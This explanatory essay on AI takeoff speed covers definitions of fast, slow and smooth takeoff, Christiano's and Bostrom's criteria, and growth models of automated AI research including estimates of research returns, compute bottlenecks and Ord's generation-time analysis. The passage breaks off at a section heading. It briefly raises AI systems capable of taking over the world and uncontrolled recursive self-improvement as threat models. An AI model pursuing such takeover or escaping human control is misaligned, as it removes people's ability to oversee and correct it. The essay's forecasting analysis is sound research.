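# Takeoff Speed and the Interval Between Human-Level and Superintelligent AI: Its Length, Its Smoothness and Who Shapes What Follows

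## Human-level AI, superintelligence and the time between them

Takeoff is the rise in artificial intelligence (AI) capability from human level to superintelligence. Human-level AI does roughly all the intellectual work a capable person can do, and superintelligence is much better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some writers expect the interval between the two to last days, and others expect decades. They also disagree about whether capability will follow its earlier trend during the interval or jump far above it.

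A takeoff is fast, in the ordinary sense of the word, if the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence is short, and slow if it is long. It is smooth if progress follows the earlier trend and discontinuous if progress departs from it abruptly. Much of the literature conflates these two distinctions, and a good deal of the debate is about that confusion.

The case for expecting such a rise goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who was a statistician on Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people could. The new machine would be a better designer still, and the process would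 leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and the machine that starts it "the last invention that man need ever make". He added the condition, which retellings often drop, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, as organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* shows. He was wrong, and his argument could not have given him a date, because it concludes that machines will design better machines without establishing how long each one will take. If each machine needs ten years to design the next, the explosion will take a century to get far. The argument also starts with a machine already far more capable than people, which is roughly where the interval ends, so it barely covers the period when machines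 are only as capable as people.

His loop is now called recursive self-improvement: AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with or without human involvement. "Intelligence explosion" now usually means an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less. Eric Drexler, who expects advanced AI to arrive as many separate services, sees recursive self-improvement as a continuum rather than a sudden switch, according to Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, which catalogues what people have meant by the word. The continuum runs from the entire world working to improve a system to a single system improving itself with almost no outside help. Technology already helps produce better technology, so on this view some weak form of the loop has been running for a long time.

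Good's condition about docility survives in the modern idea of alignment, which is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. If one system helps to build the next, the alignment of the final system may depend on the people and systems involved early on. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that made the subject widely known, the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a hopeful possibility by asking whether people could engineer the starting conditions so that they survive an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the opposite worry, that events will move too fast for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

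Can the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence be smooth, even quick, and still leave room for events during it to shape the result? That depends partly on what "shape" means, since a typing error in a training script may change a later system without anyone steering the outcome. It also depends on how long the interval is and whether it contains jumps, and the definitions already differ on both points.

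### By the calendar

Most people have in mind Bostrom's definition of takeoff speed, which is the clock time between a roughly human-level system and a strongly superintelligent one. He calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He chose these bands according to what people could do in the time available. Over decades, governments can react and engineers can test each somewhat stronger system before building the next. Over hours, nobody can do much, and the outcome depends on whatever one project happened to have in place. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, reports that Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one.

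The bands are easy to understand but rather coarse. They leave out intervals of weeks and, more seriously, much of the later disagreement falls within the middle band. Six months and nine years both count as "moderate", although a legislature could pass several laws in nine years and might pass none in six months.

Bostrom also set the upper end of his scale very high. He defined strong superintelligence as a level vastly greater than the combined intellectual power of present humanity, which is a much higher threshold than outperforming the best individual at nearly everything. Someone who measures only to the lower threshold will report a shorter interval for the same course of events. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, sets out Bostrom's bands and notes that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous.

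Another objection is to measuring takeoff in calendar time. Barnett records the view that the work needed to align the systems would be a better measure, though harder to estimate. Tobias Baumann, another writer he covers, allows for economic time, which adjusts for the rate of growth, and political time, which adjusts for the rate of social change. The reasoning behind these measures is sensible, since a year in which people learn a great deal from the systems around them is worth more than one in which they learn nothing. But calendar time has the large advantage of being easy for everyone to measure.

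### By world output

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed an economic test of takeoff speed in a February 2018 blog post. He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The same should hold at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Otherwise, takeoff is fast.

World output that grows 3% a year, roughly its pace when Christiano wrote, doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So even Christiano's "slow" takeoff includes several years in which the world economy grows about six times as fast as it did when he wrote. Christiano expected a slow takeoff but was not certain of it. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, puts Christiano's probability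 of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

One merit of the four-to-one ratio is that anyone can test it against the past. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, looked at estimates of world output over many centuries and found a case in the later Middle Ages that almost met the ratio. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, and output in 1300 was less than double what it had been 1,200 years earlier. But output had doubled at one point during those 1,200 years and then fallen back, so the case does not count.

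The test leaves out the possibility that world output never doubles in a year, which Barnett calls "no takeoff". He points out that this could happen even if somebody builds superintelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s for a very abrupt takeoff, responded to Christiano's post line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He wrote that if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counts as the first one-year doubling of output, he is happy to argue that no four-year doubling will come before it. He mainly expected growth to stay around 5% a year until everyone dies. The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about what economic output captures, because regulation and habit can keep a capable machine from raising measured output. Yudkowsky noted that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little when design is no longer what delays vaccines.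 AI could therefore take several years to pass through every level between human and superhuman while the statistics barely moved, and Christiano's test would class the takeoff as fast.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes the related point that technology can progress slowly while output rises suddenly. A reply to it contains a toy model in which AI can replace human labour perfectly, so world output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year. The total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01. The total therefore grew by a factor of 1.98 over those four years, just short of the doubling Christiano requires.

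Now change the growth rate:

- If AI output grows 2.5-fold a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output stands at 2. The total has grown 2.85-fold over the preceding four years, and the takeoff is slow.
- If AI output grows fourfold a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output stands at only 0.5. The total has grown 1.5-fold over the preceding four years, and the takeoff is fast.

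Every one of these curves is an exponential with no jumps, so in this model the test separates quick growth from very quick growth. A real jump in capability could also fail the test, so a failure doesn't show whether growth was very quick or capability jumped. Christiano's definition therefore doesn't quite define "smooth", although people often cite it as the standard way to do so.

### By milestones, and by trend

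Another approach is to choose two milestones and measure the time between them. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how fast AI improves around human level from how fast its impact on the world grows, and milestones can track either. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models takeoff, measures the time from when AI can do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to when it can do all of them, as Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, draws its milestones from AI research itself.

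Ajeya Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by results in the physical world. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she calls both of the usual endpoints slippery and asks how anyone could specify how "super" an intelligence is without naming feats it could perform. She looks instead at progress in hard technology, such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She supposes that AI automates all the intellectual work in those fields in 2028, and asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last twenty years, would then happen in each calendar year. On the classic fast view, AI capability races ahead for some months while physical technology hardly improves, and then centuries of technological progress happen within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI must first automate the physical side of making AI as well, and the change takes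 years. She adds in a footnote that a graph of AI's cognitive abilities over the same period would rise rapidly but smoothly. Whether a takeoff looks abrupt can therefore depend on what is plotted.

Milestones are useful because a person can pick the pair that matters for a decision. One commenter on forum terminology cares most about the time between when senior officials realize what is coming and when a group of AI systems becomes capable of taking over the world. The commenter admits that both endpoints are vague, but governments might take unprecedented action during that period. The drawback is that forecasters each choose their own pair, so two forecasts of "three years" may describe entirely different intervals.

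These definitions don't specify whether progress is smooth. To define smoothness, Barnett draws on the work of Katja Grace, who studies the history of technology for AI Impacts. She defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what an extrapolation of past progress would predict. She measures its size by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same gain. Barnett calls a takeoff continuous if powerful AI develops roughly in line with such an extrapolation.

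Some readers preferred "gradual" or "incremental" to "continuous", because in mathematics a continuous curve can still rise almost vertically. Barnett himself raises a harder problem. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so an observer in 1800 who extended the old trend would have missed the industrial revolution. Whether that counts as a discontinuity depends on which past the observer extends. Smoothness is relative to a chosen measure and trend, so a claim of "no jumps" is hard to check unless it specifies both.

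### The quarrel over the word "slow"

Christiano wrote in his post that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world sooner, a claim that has confused people ever since. He was comparing two scenarios that reach superintelligence on the same date. In the slow one, AI short of superintelligence has already transformed the economy by then, while in the fast one it hasn't.

Yudkowsky called this disingenuous. He argued that the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable depends on what one believes about how intelligence scales, rather than being fixed. People who hold the slow view usually expect large effects later, counting from today. On the graph he thought correct, the slow line begins to rise a little before the fast line peaks, and reaches the top afterwards. He has a point about the presentation, because the meaning of "sooner" depends on the starting point, and Christiano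 counted backwards from superintelligence while Yudkowsky counted forwards from 2021.

Several years later, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objected that "slow" had come to mean "smooth", and argued that a smooth path may well reach superintelligence earlier in calendar time. On a smooth path, useful AI appears early and researchers use it to build better AI, whereas on a sharp path nobody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end. In one hypothetical history, AI tools speed up research from the start, human-level AI arrives in 2030 and superintelligence in 2034. In another, AI is little help to researchers until a breakthrough in 2039, and superintelligence follows within a month. The first history reaches superintelligence five years sooner, even though it has a much longer interval between human-level AI and superintelligence.

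The post presents the claim that the smooth path is the earlier one as only a weak expectation. Cotra leans the other way and thinks that someone who expects a slower takeoff should probably also expect a longer wait for automated science. The two views are easier to reconcile than they look, because a slow takeoff can have two causes. If AI research is hard, everything takes longer, both before and after human level. If the difficulty is fixed and only the time when AI starts to help varies, earlier help brings every date forward. Someone who knows only that a takeoff was slow cannot tell which cause was responsible.

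The concern behind the post was that policymakers who hear "slow takeoff" will think they have plenty of time. The forum held a poll on replacement terms, including "smooth" and "sharp", "soft" and "hard", and "hare" and "tortoise". One participant objected that "smooth" and "gradual" would mislead in the same way, because they too suggest that ordinary people could keep track of events and exert control. Another proposed dropping the labels and stating the unit of time, as in a days-long, months-long or years-long takeoff. That seems the best suggestion for describing duration, and it leaves "smooth" free to describe the takeoff's shape.

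The earlier debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had already confused the terms. People classed Hanson's view as "slow", yet he argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double every few months. He did deny that one project would outpace the rest of the world. But that is a question about how widely the new capability spreads, and either answer is compatible with any view about duration.

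### Duration and smoothness vary separately

Imagine an index of AI capability on which human-level AI scores 1,000 and superintelligence 1,100. The histories below are invented.

| | Smooth | Discontinuous |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast: ten months** | The index has risen 10 points a month for three years and goes on doing so. | The index rises 10 points a year. After ten months a new training method adds the last 92 points in a week. |
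| **Slow: ten years** | The index has risen 10 points a year for decades and goes on doing so. | The index rises 5 points a year. At the end of the fourth year one discovery adds 50 points in a week, and the old pace then resumes. |

The slow-takeoff history contains the bigger discontinuity by Grace's measure. Its jump equals ten years of earlier progress, compared with about nine in the fast-takeoff history.

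People tend to forget the smooth, fast cell. Anyone in that world who had looked at the index would expect everything that happened, but they would still have only ten months. Alexander compares this to Mount Everest, whose slopes are gradual from one millimetre to the next but which nobody would want to ski down. In the slow, discontinuous world, people have ten years, but much of what they know about their systems goes out of date during one week in the middle. A plan that relies on having time suits the slow world, while a plan that relies on tomorrow's system resembling today's suits the smooth one.

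All four combinations are possible, but not necessarily equally likely. If a single jump covers the whole distance, the interval must be short, while a long interval allows more time for progress to return to a trend. One participant in the dispute over the word "slow" agreed that duration, smoothness and predictability are fairly correlated, but still wanted to distinguish them.

The wait before human-level AI, which the field calls "timelines", is a third quantity. The same participant gave an example in which the wait is long but the takeoff is smooth and short. Suppose AI improves simply because developers use more computation to train it, and that training the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ operations, while training superintelligence takes 10³⁴. Both figures are enormous, so the wait could be long. But the second is only about three times the first, so if developers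 are scaling up quickly at that point, the two systems arrive perhaps a year apart.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used a two-by-two that crosses timelines with takeoff speed. He considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination, partly because an early start would leave less unused computing power for a new system to exploit suddenly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the case for this (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common and loosely defined name for human-level AI). The post adds "continuous" to Altman's "slow" on the grounds that he probably meant both and that the argument is stronger that way. A commenter objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because the technology mostly determines its speed. On this view, OpenAI's leaders could bring human-level AI forward and still find that the interval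 before superintelligence was short.

### Where the interval starts

There is almost certainly no single day on which AI becomes human-level, though all of this assumes one. Good had already noted that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people had more imagination. According to Barnett, Baumann argues that AI is likely to pass people in some fields well before others, so a definition that needs a single moment of "human-level" will run into problems. He instead proposes tracking the share of world economic activity that autonomous AI systems account for, which doesn't require identifying such a moment.

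An AI system could be superhuman at mathematics but unreliable at long projects. It might prove a theorem that has defeated specialists, yet lose track of a six-month project by the second week. Suppose that AI passes the best mathematicians in year 0, matches a good programmer in year 1 and can run a six-month project without supervision in year 4, and that superintelligence arrives in year 6. The interval between human-level AI and superintelligence is then six, five or two years, depending only on which skill defines "human-level". In this example, the possible dates for human-level AI span four years, twice the time between the last of them and superintelligence.

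Under the strictest definition, the interval starts only when AI has caught up with humans in its last weak skill. By then it has been ahead in most other skills for years. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* gave the extreme case of an AI with superhuman speed and reading but weaker thinking, which will be far beyond any person on the day its thinking catches up. On such a definition, the interval could shrink to almost nothing even without an intelligence explosion. Milder definitions lengthen the interval. Cotra observes that people with the very shortest timelines are especially likely to be forecasting a milder sort of AGI, which exaggerates how long they think the takeoff from there to radical superintelligence will be.

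Survey forecasts of advanced AI can depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and the researchers checked and revised, compares two answers from one large survey of AI experts. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. Part of the gap is reasonable, since automating labour requires firms to deploy the machines as well as invent them. But even with a single definition, the framing of the question could shift the estimates by ten to fifteen years, which is longer than many of the takeoffs people argue about.

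Some skills affect the length of the interval much more than others. An AI that writes poor novels and cannot fold laundry may still be able to write code, design experiments and interpret the results. Those skills are used to build the next AI, so progress can speed up once AI has them, even if it is still bad at other things.

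## The feedback loop that sets the length of the interval

An AI system that can do AI research affects how soon its own replacement arrives. Its research yields systems that are more capable, or that do the same work with less computing power. A developer can then run better researchers, or more of them, on the same chips, and they find the next improvement. The interval between human-level AI and superintelligence could be very short if each cycle of this feedback loop is faster than the one before, but it could last for decades if each cycle is slower.

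In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that the first fully automated workforce could equal 20 million human researchers, with an error of about ten times in either direction. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate roughly 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of text, a day. Models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit, and the estimate treats that number as one researcher-day. It also assumes that an expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems do. If it costs a hundred times as much, the workforce shrinks to 200,000, still far more than the thousands that frontier companies now employ.

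Better chips feed the loop too, but hardware improvements usually take years because of manufacturing and construction, while a company can use better software in its own laboratory almost at once. Most of the modelling therefore holds the stock of chips fixed to estimate how far software alone could take the process. "Software" here covers algorithms, training data, code and ways of getting more out of a finished model.

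### The growth model

Most attempts to model the loop adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 for the economy as a whole. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where

- A is software quality, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises.
- E is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for how good and how fast they are.
- λ (lambda) is the return to adding labour at any one time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Below 1 they make less than twice as much, because they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another.
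- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The higher it is, the more labour it takes to improve software that is already good.

The growth rate of A shows whether progress is speeding up. Dividing both sides by A gives

(1/A) · dA/dt = A^(−β) · E^λ

When people do the research, E does not depend on A. If a company keeps the same number of researchers, the growth rate falls as the software improves. If β is 1, the growth rate halves every time A doubles. Steady progress therefore requires a growing workforce, as economists have found in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to rise a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues estimate that at the present pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow that much in months or years.

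Full automation ties E to A. Suppose A measures how efficiently a model runs. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Chan and colleagues get the same relation when A measures how efficiently developers can train a model, but they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in capability. They call this assumption potentially questionable. Putting kA in place of E gives

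(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A^(λ−β)

where c = k^λ is another constant. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate climbs as A climbs. If the two are equal, A grows at a constant rate. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls and progress fades, even though AI does all the research.

Researchers usually express this condition with the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Whether people or AIs do the research, doubling research effort multiplies software quality by 2^r over the long run. Researchers can therefore estimate r from past research done by people, by comparing the growth of software quality with the growth of research effort.

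To see how much the answer matters, suppose that getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes ten doublings of A, and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The figure of ten doublings is invented, but the arithmetic follows from the equation.

| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 24% shorter | about 18 months |
| 0 | the same | 45 months |
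| −0.39 | 31% longer | about 17 years |

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

The top row uses Chan and colleagues' numbers. They averaged the central values of the estimates of λ and β for three fields of AI research in Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. This gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39.

Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling takes 1/1.31 of the time, or 76%. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5, and Chan and colleagues round this up to 9. They set the length of the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to halve the computing power that training requires. The second doubling takes 3.4 months, the fifth 1.5 months and the ninth about two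 weeks. The total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then software quality is 512 times its starting level, and a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The result is less solid than the simple calculation makes it look. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers produces about 2.6 times as much progress, which is odd because λ is supposed to account for duplicated work. Other modellers cap λ at 1. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, β has to fall to 0.72, and progress takes about 23 months to reach the tenfold pace. This is because the ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, while the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β.

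The starting pace could instead be too slow. The 4.5-month figure describes research that people still direct, and a sudden workforce of millions would presumably begin faster.

The tenfold figure also applies only to software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the same loop and assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power. If that is right and the supply of chips stays fixed, making software progress ten times faster makes overall AI progress about five times faster.

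Software quality is also different from intelligence. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably make little difference to the world. In the model, though, an AI that is 512 times cheaper to run counts as 512 times as many researchers. Nobody has established how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence, so 17 months is only the time to reach a certain pace, and superintelligence could arrive before or after that point.

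### How uncertain r is

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 90% probability, if their model is right) is 1.069 to 3.212. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning (in which systems learn by trial and reward) both extend below 1. One is 0.727 to 2.094 and the other is 0.380 to 2.708. The evidence therefore favours acceleration, but in two of the three fields it leaves ample room for the loop to fizzle out.

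The intervals also don't account for problems with the data, which Ho and Whitfill acknowledge. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Counting only language papers misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which owe much to computer vision research. Counting every vision paper would be no better, since most have nothing to do with language. For output, they had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

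A second measure of effort uses OpenAI's spending on computing power and its number of staff. Computing power grew at a rate of 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85 (on a logarithmic scale), and computing power took about two-thirds of the budget. Weighted by budget share, research inputs grew at about 1.15, while software efficiency grew at about 1.1. That puts r at roughly 0.96, whereas the paper counts put it above 1. This measure is also flawed, because it leaves out academic research that OpenAI used. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than the company's, so including it would raise r.

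Chan and colleagues give another reason to suspect that the estimates are too high. These estimates come from years when developers were also training much larger models, and some software improvements only work well at a large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives large gains in big training runs and relatively small gains in small ones. If computing power stopped growing, software might therefore improve more slowly than the record suggests. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise r. One brilliant researcher may also be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, in which case gains in capability enlarge the workforce by more than they do in the model.

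Jones built his equation for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, but the AI loop would multiply that effort many times over within a few years, so even a perfect estimate would describe the wrong conditions. The equation also places no limit on how much research can happen at once, which implies that an infinite workforce would finish everything immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that experiments take time to run and that some discoveries have to come before others. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version that limits parallel work, but it is harder to estimate.

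### Computing power for experiments

The model accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β, but leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test them. How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. A careful researcher can learn more from fewer tests, but some ideas can only be tested in a large training run.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily labour can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing computing power. If σ is below 1, the scarce input limits progress, and beyond some point additional researchers achieve almost nothing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that with σ above 1, the earlier condition still applies, and the loop explodes only if λ exceeds β. With σ below 1, it explodes only if ideas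 get easier to find as software improves. But then a fixed group of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, uses 27 yearly observations of four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages in that time, and the developers used much more of it per employee. The size of that response implies a σ of 2.58, so labour and computing power look like good substitutes.

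Then they replaced raw computing power with near-frontier experiments, counted as how many training runs of the latest size a developer could afford for research. Frontier models had grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

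So the same data support an explosion or rule it out, depending on what researchers need computing power for. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power by company and year, so they set it at one-third of training computing power throughout, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This effectively assumes that the number of frontier experiments stayed constant, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of R&D computing power and final training runs took 10%. That ratio of experiments to training is 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu used, though the definitions may differ.

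Ho and Whitfill also consider the case in between, where σ is exactly 1. The effect of extra AI labour then shrinks by computing power's share of the budget, about two-thirds. Their estimates of r shrink by the same proportion, which puts them all below 1.

A loop that eventually stalls could still speed up software progress a great deal first. In Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a version of the formula with σ at about 0.83 implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would raise the pace of software progress about 30-fold. A commenter objected that the ratio of labour to computing power has already varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming the hard limit that the formula predicts. Davidson accepted the point and concluded that the compute bottleneck is probably weaker than he had assumed, but added that the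 objection has less force if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments.

More efficient software does not settle whether a shortage of computing power for experiments will slow research. An algorithm that halves the computing power needed for training also halves what an experiment needs, but it lets developers train a frontier model that is effectively twice as large, and the next experiment has to match that scale. Better extrapolation from small experiments to large ones would help. Researchers can already do some of this, but nobody knows how far it extends. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they discover, though only a few companies could afford to run the test at the largest scale.

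### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

Language models have been trained mainly on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. Developers have partly avoided this limit in mathematics and programming, where a model can make its own attempts and learn from the ones that work. The method suits AI research fairly well, because a change to a training program either speeds up training or doesn't. In biology, checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that AI is more likely to accelerate first in narrow skills, such as making algorithms more efficient, while broader abilities lag. The feedback loop needs only the narrow skills, so it could run quickly for some time without bringing superintelligence much closer.

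Tasks that AI cannot do also slow progress. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's computing needs to zero, total efficiency would only double. Some steps also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the step that is holding it back.

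In a 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, progress can overcome this brake. The model includes both hardware and software research, which help each other, so feedback loops too weak to accelerate alone may do so together. Chan and colleagues report its finding that automation can still trigger explosive growth if it advances fast enough in both fields. This shows what is possible in principle, but there are no good data on which tasks will resist automation or for how long.

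People still do many of those tasks, so the loop is not yet closed. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate its current strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the extra research effort from one more point of capability, and the response of capability to better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1. They put the return to research at about 1 and the response to algorithms at 6.5, so each point on the index has to add about 15% to research effort to reach that threshold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

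The observed productivity gain is about 9% per point. This spreads the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in their own productivity over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but the gain per point has been growing. The threshold is also uncertain. It would be about 11% with a return to research of 1.39, the value used for the 17-month figure.

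Training runs are harder to rush. They can take three months or more, however capable the researchers are. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could get steadily shorter. Developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. It is unclear how far either method can reduce the delay, and the answer greatly affects the mathematics of the feedback loop.

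### Improvement in generations

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. The curve in Chan and colleagues' model goes vertical at that point, two months after the tenfold pace arrives. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. He asks what makes the curve go vertical, because the cause shows where the model must fail.

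In the equation, every improvement enlarges the workforce immediately, but researchers have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The howl of feedback sounds continuous, but its volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. The steps in AI research may last months or years.

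Let Aₙ be capability after n trips round the loop. Each trip adds an amount f(Aₙ) that depends on how capable the system already is:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If every trip around the feedback loop takes the same time, only finitely many fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however fast f grows. With f(A) = A², capability becomes infinite at a definite date in the continuous equation, whereas in the stepwise version it grows faster than any ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date.

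Ord calls the length of a trip the generation time, Tₙ, and lets it vary. His theorem states that capability goes to infinity by a finite date if and only if two things are true:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher's paradox of infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- The improvements add up to an infinite total. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

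The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an example of this feedback loop in 1985. Suppose researchers that are themselves AIs are trying to double the speed of the computers they run on, and the first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed has doubled infinitely many times.

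Infinitely many generations can't fit into a finite time if the length of each one shrinks towards zero too slowly. Suppose the generations take 2 years, then 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 and so on. Ten generations take 5.9 years, a hundred take 10.4 and a thousand take about 15, and the total grows without limit as more are added.

Larger improvements per trip cannot compensate for generation times that shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, each trip multiplies capability by 2^A, but the generation time falls only as 1/n and the curve never goes vertical. In another, the nth trip adds only 1/n to capability, but the generation time falls slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the curve does go vertical.

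Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Each loop probably has some minimum length. Rewriting the software tools around a model may take seconds, but short loops like this improve only a small part of the system, and there is soon nothing left to fix. Improving pretraining, the main stage of training, takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

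A floor on the length of each generation turns the explosion into a very fast exponential. If Solomonoff's example had a floor of three months, a figure chosen here for illustration, the first four doublings would still take 45 months. Speed would then double every three months, or grow 16-fold a year, instead of becoming infinite at year four. Ord finds a course of this kind quite plausible, provided that each generation improves on the last by a fixed proportion. Progress starts at the pace of human research, accelerates as the generations get shorter, becomes a much faster exponential once they reach the floor, and levels off as capability approaches some limit. That limit might come from physics, the training data or the type of AI, and it could be well short of the greatest possible intelligence.

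Ruling out a vertical line does not rule out a short interval, because superintelligence doesn't require infinite capability. Ord notes that AI research at a steady ten times the human pace would fit a decade of progress into each year without an explosion. The time between AI generations can still lengthen the schedule considerably. If the equation behind the 17 months keeps the same λ and β, but the workforce improves only once every three months instead of continuously, the tenfold pace arrives after about nine generations, or 27 months.

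Ord's result also implies that a few accurate measurements cannot settle whether growth will become infinite, because that depends on the whole future course of the feedback loop. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is equally consistent with the start of a mathematical singularity and with growth that never becomes infinite. For this reason, he suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

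### How many generations fit

The number of generations in the interval is separate from its length. The following figures are invented, except for the 17 months.

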